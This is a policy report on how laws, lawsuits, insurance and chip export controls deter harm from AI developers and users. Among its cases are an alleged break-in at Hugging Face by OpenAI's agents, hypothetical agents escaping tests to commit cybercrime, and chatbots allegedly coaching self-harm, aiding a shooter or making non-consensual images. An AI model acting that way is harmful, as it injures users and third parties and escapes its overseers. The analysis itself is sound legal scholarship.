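The UK's Online Safety Act regulates online services according to what people can do on them. X is a "user-to-user" service because its users can see what others post. When Grok's account published an altered photograph in reply to a request, other users could see it, so X had to deal with the risk as it would with any illegal picture.

xAI built the model, but the Act gives the duties to the provider of the service where users encounter the content. On Grok's separate website and app, a person could make a picture without showing it to any other user. The Act covers a chatbot of this kind only in certain cases, for instance if it searches several websites or provides pornography. This is the gap that Ofcom pointed out in January 2026. It didn't matter that one company owned both X and Grok.

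The EU's ban on nudifier systems avoids this problem, because it applies to the provider whether or not anyone shares the picture.

### How the laws compare

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | How a breach comes to light | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers offering them in the EU | Evaluation, risk reduction, cybersecurity, incident reports | Company reports, information requests, evaluations, complaints, whistleblowers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests; no fine reported |
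| EU AI Act, banned systems | Providers and deployers | No banned uses; safeguards against intimate and child abuse images | Complaints, tests and inspections | 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small firms) | Nudifier ban in force since 2 December |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Company reports, published documents, whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Public allegation against OpenAI; no publicly known penalty |
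| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Company reports, state oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| UK Online Safety Act | User-to-user, search and pornography services | Risk assessment and protection against illegal content | Complaints, Ofcom's tests and information requests | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | X under investigation; a nudification site fined over age checks |

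The largest difference is in the penalties. For a model developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the EU's maximum is

3% × $40 billion = $1.2 billion.

That is 1,200 times California's maximum penalty for one violation and 400 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. A company of this size takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes.

In the earlier example, a developer saved $20 million by leaving out a misuse filter. Even if California were certain to detect the omission, a $1 million penalty would not offset the savings unless the attorney general could prove 20 separate violations. A $1.2 billion fine would offset them if the developer thought there was a 1.7% chance of having to pay.

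The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first offence, since a fine has to be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach. The limit depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags behind the turnover of a fast-growing company. If a company's turnover doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion, its maximum fine during the second year would be only $600 million. The law firm Freshfields points out that the calculation uses the turnover of the whole corporate group, so a developer can't lower the limit by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

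Even so, a state that wants to deter a large developer with fines alone would need much higher caps. SB 53's penalties are better suited to getting companies to file their documents. Preparing a report costs far less than $1 million, and a company gains little by refusing unless the report would reveal something it badly wants to hide.

### Do these laws require disclosure instead of safety?

Critics object that laws such as SB 53 mostly require companies to describe their safeguards and do not set a level of safety that a model must reach. A developer could publish a weak framework, follow it faithfully and release a dangerous model without breaking the law. Virkkunen said that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. SB 53 doesn't give California a general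 power to stop such a release.

The law also gives companies a perverse incentive to promise less. It penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises demanding tests has more ways to break the law.

Supporters of disclosure reply that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed safety standards for frontier models. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens its promises. They also let employees report breaches of specific commitments. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published a framework and the law required the company to follow it.

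This reply supports starting with disclosure but gives little reason to stop there. Disclosure relies on people such as customers, investors and journalists to react, and a company that is willing to look bad can ignore them. It works least well when the risk falls mainly on people who may never have bought anything from the company. A state could keep the frameworks and add a few minimum precautions, such as testing for cyber capability before release and isolating dangerous tests from the internet.

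The criticism applies less to the EU, where developers have to reduce systemic risks and the Commission can have a model withdrawn. But in practice the EU also relies on what companies tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Their concern is reasonable, because developers will notice if the Commission never checks their claims. But it has been able to do so only since August, and four months is too short a time to conclude that it won't.

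### Do they burden careful and small developers?

The opposite complaint is that these laws take up careful companies' time and money while doing little to stop careless ones. A careful developer finds more problems and files more reports, so a regulator has more written evidence to use against it than against a careless developer, which may have nothing to report. Small developers also have to spend a larger share of their budgets on lawyers to find out whether a law applies to them.

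For large companies, the extra cost is probably modest. Many frontier developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and a company that tests its models properly has most of what it needs for the reports. The differences between jurisdictions' rules are a greater difficulty. New York allows 72 hours for an incident report, California usually allows 15 days, and the EU's code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Other states, including Illinois with SB 315, have also taken up frontier AI. A company can adopt the shortest deadline everywhere, but it still has to check each incident against several definitions. This is a fair argument for a single federal law, provided that law replaces the state duties rather than just removing them.

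California and New York largely spare small companies through their revenue thresholds. In the EU, Article 99 limits fines for small firms to the lower of the two maximum amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000 for a breach in the 3% category. Article 101, which covers model developers, has no such rule. Its limit is the higher of the two amounts, so the same firm could in theory be fined €15 million, one and a half times its annual turnover. The fixed amount is the higher one for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Fines must be proportionate, which should prevent such a fine in most cases, but a founder reading the law can't be sure of that. Lawmakers could easily extend the lower limit to small model developers.

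But exempting small companies could also exempt dangerous models. Few small companies can afford to train a frontier model today, but reaching a given level of capability takes less computing power each year. A start-up with a dangerous model and too little money to pay damages would probably fall below California's revenue threshold. A better rule would exempt small developers whose models are harmless but require the most important tests for any model that may be dangerous. Governments could keep testing affordable by running some of the tests themselves, as the UK's AI Security Institute already does for large developers.

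## Lawsuits, criminal charges and insurance

Anyone harmed by a model can sue its developer, even if the developer is a start-up too small to be covered by California's SB 53. Lawsuits don't depend on a regulator's budget, and the threat of damages extends to risks that safety rules don't cover. But a claimant has to connect the injury to something the developer did or failed to do, which is hard when someone else chose to misuse the model.

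### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable injury. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI follows this pattern, alleging that the company had a duty to make ChatGPT safe, did not test it adequately or warn of its risks, and so contributed to violence and death in the state. Hand's formula helps only to determine whether the company took enough care.

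Product liability concerns the product a company sold rather than how carefully the company behaved. The claimant must prove that the product was defective when it left the maker and that the defect caused the injury. The maker's care is no defence if the flaw arose in manufacturing. When the flaw is in the design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which requires much of Hand's comparison of costs and benefits.

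The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days, without a doctor's approval, before she died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI's public rulebook for its models firmly forbids reproducing copyrighted text but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. The family's lawyers argue from this difference that an alternative design was possible, because OpenAI knew how to build the guardrail she needed.

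The comparison doesn't show how much useful help people would lose under such a guardrail. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and a ban on all medical answers would deny help to many of them. A narrow rule against giving plans for stopping a prescribed drug would block far fewer useful answers, so it is a stronger candidate for a reasonable alternative.

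Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not require carelessness or a defect. For example, a company that blasts rock pays for the damage even if it took every precaution. American courts generally reserve this rule for uncommon activities that stay highly dangerous despite reasonable care. That makes it a poor fit for ordinary chatbots, which many people use, but a better fit for releasing a model that can take over a company's network, which few companies can do.

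The EU has made some claims easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) points out that the EU never adopted a companion directive on AI liability.

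### When somebody else does the harm

A claimant usually has to show that the injury would not have happened without the developer's failure, and that the two are connected closely enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. Another person's deliberate crime often breaks that connection, but it may not if the risk of that crime is what made the developer's conduct careless.

OpenAI disputes that it is responsible for a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six in April 2025. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* describes messages to ChatGPT from an account tied to the accused gunman. In the hours before the attack, he allegedly asked about suicide, when the student union was busiest, and how the country would react to a shooting there.

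Survivors of the Florida State University shooting and victims' families have sued OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

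The argument about factual information is strong for each answer alone, since a student could have told him when the building was busy, but it is weaker for the whole conversation. If the records are accurate, one system received all of these questions within hours, and a safeguard could have checked them together.

The standard of proof can also leave a gap in deterrence. Civil courts usually ask whether the developer's failure more likely than not caused the harm. In the earlier example, the first filter prevents four-fifths of the expected disasters, so a victim of a company that left it out can argue that it would probably have prevented the harm. The second filter prevents only half of the remaining disasters, which does not meet the "more likely than not" standard, so a company could leave it out and win every case, even if the filter cost almost nothing.

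Causation is even harder to prove when someone has altered an open-weight model. The developer can argue that the model refused harmful requests when it was released and that someone else removed this safeguard. Under the EU directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

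The victim may not know which model the attacker used. OpenAI could identify an account it believed was the accused gunman's and pass the information to the police. When an attacker runs a model on his own computer, the developer has no such record. As under the EU's ban on nudifier systems, the developer's liability may then depend largely on how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

Causation is simpler when the output itself is the injury, as with the altered photographs that Grok made and published.

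### Allegations, settlements and rulings

| Case | Main allegation | Latest publicly reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, federal court in Florida | A chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | **Ruling** in May 2025 let most claims proceed; **settlement** announced in January 2026 |
| Suits over GPT-4o, including the Wan case, California state courts | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or gave dangerous advice | **Allegations**, which OpenAI contests |
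| Shooting victims v. OpenAI, federal court in Florida | ChatGPT helped the gunman plan | **Allegations**; OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss the amended suits |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman, state court | OpenAI hid ChatGPT's dangers and released it carelessly | **Procedural ruling** in September 2026 returned the case to state court |
| Virginia, Oregon and individual claimants v. xAI or related companies | Grok made sexual images of people without their consent | **Allegations** |

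Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her son's death. The case produced an early ruling on whether a chatbot can be a product. Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The defendants, including Google, later agreed to settle with Garcia and other families.

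The settlement avoided a trial and an appeal, so the ruling has limited force elsewhere. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that OpenAI now relies on a free speech defence in one of the shooting cases, which a victim's widow disputes. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) describes the company's newest request for dismissal. Settlements may deter developers by costing them money, but when the terms are secret, other companies can't tell how much a similar failure would cost.

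In one of the Grok lawsuits, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, alleges that Grok made sexual images of her. xAI sued her in return, arguing that she had broken its terms of service by suing outside Texas. Such a clause could force victims who have accounts on a platform to sue where its owner prefers, though it should be harder to enforce against people who never signed up.

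Florida's suit against OpenAI alleges negligence and unfair and deceptive business practices, and Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that it also includes product liability. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, which includes cases where a company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

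The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. A hundred misleading advertisements, counted separately, would cost OpenAI at most $1 million. If the court counted each of two million users as a violation, the maximum would be $20 billion. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state.

Florida also claims that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the community. Tim Kaye, a law professor quoted by Arradondo in *Florida attorney general investigates OpenAI, claims ChatGPT assisted FSU mass shooter*, describes this claim as the state's fallback in the absence of AI regulations. A public nuisance claim suits a government that wants to prevent future harm as well as collect money for past injuries.

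A federal judge returned the Florida suit against OpenAI and Altman to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Attorney General James Uthmeier then asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. No decision on the request was publicly known by early December.

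An injunction could restrain a company that treats damages as a cost of doing business. But Uthmeier supports his request for one with OpenAI's own disclosures about the Hugging Face attack and with Altman's calls for the industry to slow down. Other developers may conclude that candour will be used against them in court. That risk strengthens the case for lower penalties when a company reports its own failures.

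### Charging for disasters too large to compensate

Damages can't deter a developer from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it or destroy the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident whose victims can be compensated in court, the developer should also pay punitive damages for the larger disaster it risked.

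Courts usually award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would allow them here without either, since their purpose is to make the developer pay for the risk it created. In simplified form,

extra damages per accident = expected harm from the disaster ÷ chance of a compensable accident.

Suppose each deployment of a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is

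$1 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $1 million per deployment.

If one deployment in a thousand causes a compensable accident, each accident must carry

$1 million ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000) = $1 billion

of extra damages. The developer then expects to pay $1 million per deployment for the catastrophic risk, as well as ordinary compensation. Polinsky and Shavell's rule for fines uses the same division, with the chance of detection in place of the chance of an accident.

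A start-up with $100 million in assets could pay at most a tenth of that award, and would expect to pay no more than $100,000 per deployment. The proposal therefore works for small developers only if they must buy insurance. A fair premium to cover the extra damages would be $1 million per deployment.

Extra damages for small accidents help prevent a catastrophe only if the same precautions reduce the risk of both. A developer that halves its accidents by improving the model's medical advice saves $500,000 in expected extra damages per deployment, even if the model remains just as likely to help someone attack a power grid. Weil would therefore set the largest awards for accidents that could have been prevented by precautions that also reduce catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes from a test and damages a company's network is a better candidate for a large award than a chatbot that gives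 the wrong dose of a drug.

Estimating the probabilities is a serious obstacle. No jury has the data to tell whether the chance of disaster is one in a million or one in 100,000, but the difference would raise the award from $1 billion to $10 billion. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A $1 billion award on top of $10 million in compensation would be a hundred times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, which makes it hard to defend an award for harm that has not happened to anyone.

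A legislature could set the charge and collect it as a fee before deployment. Juries would not have to guess, and the developer would pay even if no small accident came first. But officials would still have to estimate the risk, and they would have to do it without the information that a real accident provides.

### Criminal charges without proof of fault

Florida is also considering criminal charges against OpenAI. Uthmeier said in April 2026 that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). The investigation relies on a Florida rule that treats someone who aids or counsels a crime as a principal offender. It was still open on 1 June, when the Attorney General's Office announced the civil case (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led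 Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). No charge against the company was publicly known by early December.

The aiding rule fits poorly because it normally requires an intention that the crime take place, and nothing made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting or knew of the plan. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier correctly says that corporate criminal liability is nothing new, but prosecutors usually establish a company's guilt through what its employees did and knew. A charge based on gross carelessness would suit these facts better, though prosecutors would still have to prove causation.

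In September, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Legislators could require prosecutors to prove fault, or they could make the offence one of strict liability, where the harmful result is enough to convict.

Strict criminal liability has advantages for deterrence. A company could not escape liability by avoiding tests that might reveal a danger, and prosecutors would not have to reconstruct what dozens of employees knew. Managers can also be held liable, and they may worry more about a conviction than about a fine on their employer. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rodents in a warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that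 he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, but not that he intended it.

A company can keep rats out of a food warehouse more easily than it can prevent every harmful use of a general-purpose model. If any serious misuse made the developer criminally liable, even a company with excellent safeguards would eventually be guilty. Its managers might abandon valuable products or hide incidents. The public would also learn little from a conviction about who had behaved badly. The *Model Penal Code* therefore restricts strict liability to minor offences that carry no prison sentence.

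The UK's Bribery Act 2010 offers a compromise. A company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar AI offence would make developers prove that they had tested their models and maintained reasonable safeguards. This would keep much of the pressure on companies to look for dangers without convicting those that had done so properly. Managers should still go to prison only if prosecutors prove that they were personally reckless or worse.

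### When insurance reduces risk

Insurance pays victims whom a bankrupt developer could not, but it can also make the developer less careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out how to tell whether it makes accidents less likely or merely spreads their cost:

1. Start with an ideal market in which companies are rational and well informed, and courts make them pay for all the harm they cause. They already take the right amount of care, so insurance can't improve it.
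2. Add the distortions of a real market. A company may be judgment-proof, overconfident, in a race with rivals or hoping for a government bailout. These distortions leave something for an insurer to correct.
3. Add insurance. The company now bears less of the cost of an accident and has less reason to prevent one, an effect called moral hazard. Higher coverage limits make it stronger.
4. Add the insurer's efforts to reduce claims. It can charge riskier companies more, leave them to pay part of each loss, inspect them, require safeguards or refuse cover. It can also fund safety research.
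5. Compare the two effects. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

Suppose the law requires the start-up with $100 million to insure against the full $2 billion loss. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair annual premium is $20 million without the $5 million filter described earlier and $4 million with it. Spending $5 million on the filter saves the start-up $16 million in premiums, so it installs the filter it would otherwise have left out.

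Suppose instead that the insurer can't tell whether the filter works and charges every developer the same. The filter no longer reduces the premium, so the start-up leaves it out. A large company that would have installed the filter if uninsured now has no financial reason to either. Insurance then makes the disaster more likely as well as spreading its cost.

Trout expects insurers to help most with rare, catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, who can't punish a company by taking their business elsewhere. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of a test and commits major cybercrimes, which looked less hypothetical after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following July. Insurers have less to add for frequent, minor product accidents, because the risk of losing customers already gives companies some reason to prevent them.

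Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites research on environmental damage which found that companies with limited assets take too little care and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Car insurers have jointly funded research into safer vehicles and published crash ratings. But insurers have also underpriced policies to win customers, accepted superficial compliance as proof of safety and helped clients hide information.

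Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate for frontier AI. A few large developers would have to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably with a specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The mandate would forbid pure captives, insurers that a developer owns to cover only itself, because they bring in no outside money or scrutiny. Trout works for an AI insurance company that could benefit from a larger market, though he says it did not fund the research.

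Members of a mutual insurer would pay for each other's disasters, so each would have a reason to watch the others. But they would also share an interest in low premiums and easy inspections, so a regulator should check the mutual's prices and be able to see its inspection reports.

Insurance can do little about malicious users, since nobody can buy cover for a crime they intend to commit. In Trout's words, "Insurers will never replace the police." But an insurer might cover a developer whose carelessness helped a criminal, because the developer did not intend the attack.

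### The nuclear precedent and today's exclusions

American nuclear operators already share the cost of disasters under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor site has about $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across 95 reactors.

The Act limits the industry's liability, and Congress would have to decide how to meet any cost above the two layers. A very large accident could easily exceed them. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost well over $100 billion. Insurers paid only about $71 million for the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the second layer has never been used.

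Nuclear operators also have a small number of similar plants, long operating records and a regulator that can shut them down. AI developers keep changing their products, and there are fewer of them to share a loss. If six developers had to provide the same $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion. Tran also objects to public support because governments could justify backing nuclear power or vaccines by their clear public benefits, but it is less obvious that taxpayers should cover a private AI company's disasters.

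Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk rather than regulate it. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers including W. R. Berkley have proposed much broader exclusions. But some are testing policies for particular losses, such as those from chatbot errors. Tran considers these losses easier to insure because the victims and costs are easier to identify.

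These exclusions could deter careless use if a hospital or bank had to choose a safer system to get cover. But a company can keep using AI without insurance, and if it then can't pay for a disaster, its victims are worse off than if it had been insured. Banning such exclusions would protect victims only if insurers still sold the policies.

### When the developer, user and victim are in different countries

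Victims abroad often sue in the developer's home courts, where it has money and records. In October 2026, LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* reported that the boy's parents had filed a case in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's death in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Suing there avoids having to enforce a foreign judgment, but an American judge may send a case abroad if another country's courts are better placed to hear it.

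Suppose a man in Brazil uses an American company's model to attack a hospital in Germany, and a patient is injured. A German court would usually apply German law because the injury happened there. If the company sells its model in Germany, the patient may be able to sue it there and collect from its assets in the EU. The revised Product Liability Directive also lets individuals such as the patient claim against an importer or authorised representative in the EU when the manufacturer is outside it. The hospital could not use the directive to recover its own losses.

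The patient's position is much worse if the attacker used an open-weight model from a small company with no customers or assets in Europe. A German court might not have jurisdiction over the company, and a court in the company's own country might refuse to enforce the judgment. Florida bases its claim of jurisdiction over OpenAI on the company's millions of users and millions of dollars in revenue in the state. A developer that only posted a file online has far weaker ties to the places where people download it.

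Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local firm's responsibility may be fairly clear, while the American developer's remains unsettled. The local firm may also have little money, and the victim may be unable to recover damages from the developer, even if it is better able to pay.

International compensation funds could help, and Tran uses nuclear treaties and vaccine injury schemes as models, but he doubts that rival states will readily agree to a fund for AI. A country can do more on its own by requiring companies that sell AI there to keep insurance and a legal representative within its borders. People harmed by a commercial product would then have someone to sue, but the requirement would not help against an anonymous attacker using a downloaded model.

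## Keeping dangerous capabilities from malicious users: chips, model weights and access

Fines, lawsuits and prison do little to deter attackers who stay anonymous, live beyond a court's reach or care more about causing harm than about being punished. Denying them chips, model weights and access to models can work even if nobody catches them.

To attack a hospital's network with AI, an attacker needs a capable model and chips to run it on. They can get access to both by opening an account with a developer such as OpenAI, which can verify their identity and monitor their requests. They can also steal a model's weights or download an open-weight model, and run it on bought or rented chips. Restricting one of these routes achieves little if another is easy.

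The routes also need different amounts of computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, but running a large model takes only a few servers. Limits on chips therefore mostly affect governments and large companies, while a lone criminal is more likely to run into limits on access to models.

### US chip controls in December 2026

The American company Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train and run advanced AI. The United States began broadly restricting sales of such chips to China in October 2022, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*, and tightened the rules a year later after Nvidia designed products that fell just below the limits. The restrictions are mainly meant to preserve the American lead in AI and keep the chips from foreign militaries, and any effect on criminals is indirect.

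The current rules come mostly from two documents. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in January. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises the second, a rule that took effect on 19 November.

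| What a company wants to do | US rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 from the US to China | Needs a licence; officials decide case by case if the exporter meets set conditions |
| Export more powerful chips to China | Needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse |
| Send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Needs a licence, unless the customer belongs to an American company and the required monthly reports are filed |
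| Supply chips to a data centre, in any country, that gives Chinese companies large amounts of remote computing power | Needs a licence |
| Export a model's weights | No specific control; the November rule removed the one from January 2025 |

The rule on data centres also applies to customers from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. To sell H200s to China, an exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for theirs. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the US. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The laboratory can confirm how powerful a chip is but not who will use it, so the check on users depends heavily on the buyer's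 honesty.

US officials approved sales of 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports these figures, which a committee of the House of Representatives published. The approvals included 272,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military.

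Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than the US approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) notes that a Commerce Department official described shipments as very few in July, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s. The approvals are therefore a poor measure of China's computing power, though they are better evidence of how many chips officials were willing to let through.

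Congress may soon tighten the rules through three bills that are not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers had agreed by 4 December to attach them to the annual defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips abroad, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

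### False customers and dummy servers

An export licence depends on knowing the end user, the customer who will actually use the chips. Smugglers get round this requirement by naming a false end user. Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, of sending more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China with paperwork that named users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order for 27 servers, which went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. The indictment alleges that soon afterwards one of Lui's associates told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China.

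Inspectors who visit the supposed customer don't always detect diversion. In a larger case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as a front for Chinese buyers. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers when the manufacturer came to audit the stock, and later prepared some of them for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

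Inspectors could have exposed this trick by switching on a few servers, but not by counting boxes and reading labels. One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The charges against the other two defendants remain allegations, and one of those defendants was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

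Punishment has a better chance of deterring these middlemen than their customers, because many of the middlemen have homes, businesses and bank accounts in the US. The maximum sentence for conspiring to break the export law is 20 years, but actual sentences can be much shorter. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports one of a year and a day. Given the evidence that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, the number of inspectors probably matters more than the maximum sentence. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that the US is now sending more export-control officers to its embassies.

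### Checking where a chip is

A chip that could prove its location would make dummy servers much less useful. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check location using signal delay. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

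Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer within 5 milliseconds of sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow answer proves much less, since an ordinary network fault can also cause a delay. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, in which case the manufacturer would know that something may be wrong but not where the chip has gone.

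Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can report where the company's chips are. When first released, it was voluntary and could not switch a chip off. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that it covers over 100,000 chips. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

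Nvidia can threaten to cut off a customer's supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must join the tracking system to become official partners, which gives them preferred access to scarce chips. This should persuade a company that needs Nvidia's next product, but not a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment.

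### Checking who rents the computing power

Chinese companies could legally rent remote access to chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them. The US announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing rule, and it had no replacement until last month. Mint cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power.

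The November rule tries to close this gap by making data centres check their customers. It applies when a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100, an older Nvidia chip than the H200, scores about 16,000, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

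The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. The rule counts chips in networked data centres together, so splitting them between buildings on the same network doesn't lower the count.

Exporters must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether any customer is ultimately Chinese-owned. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the government will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This is a sensible way to deal with companies that prefer not to know. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

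It is too early to tell how well this will work. A customer can hide its owners behind a chain of companies, and officials would have to check claims about thousands of machines in other countries. Investigations can also be slow. Reuters reports that the US put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on a trade blacklist in November, after authorities had spent more than two years investigating whether it had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

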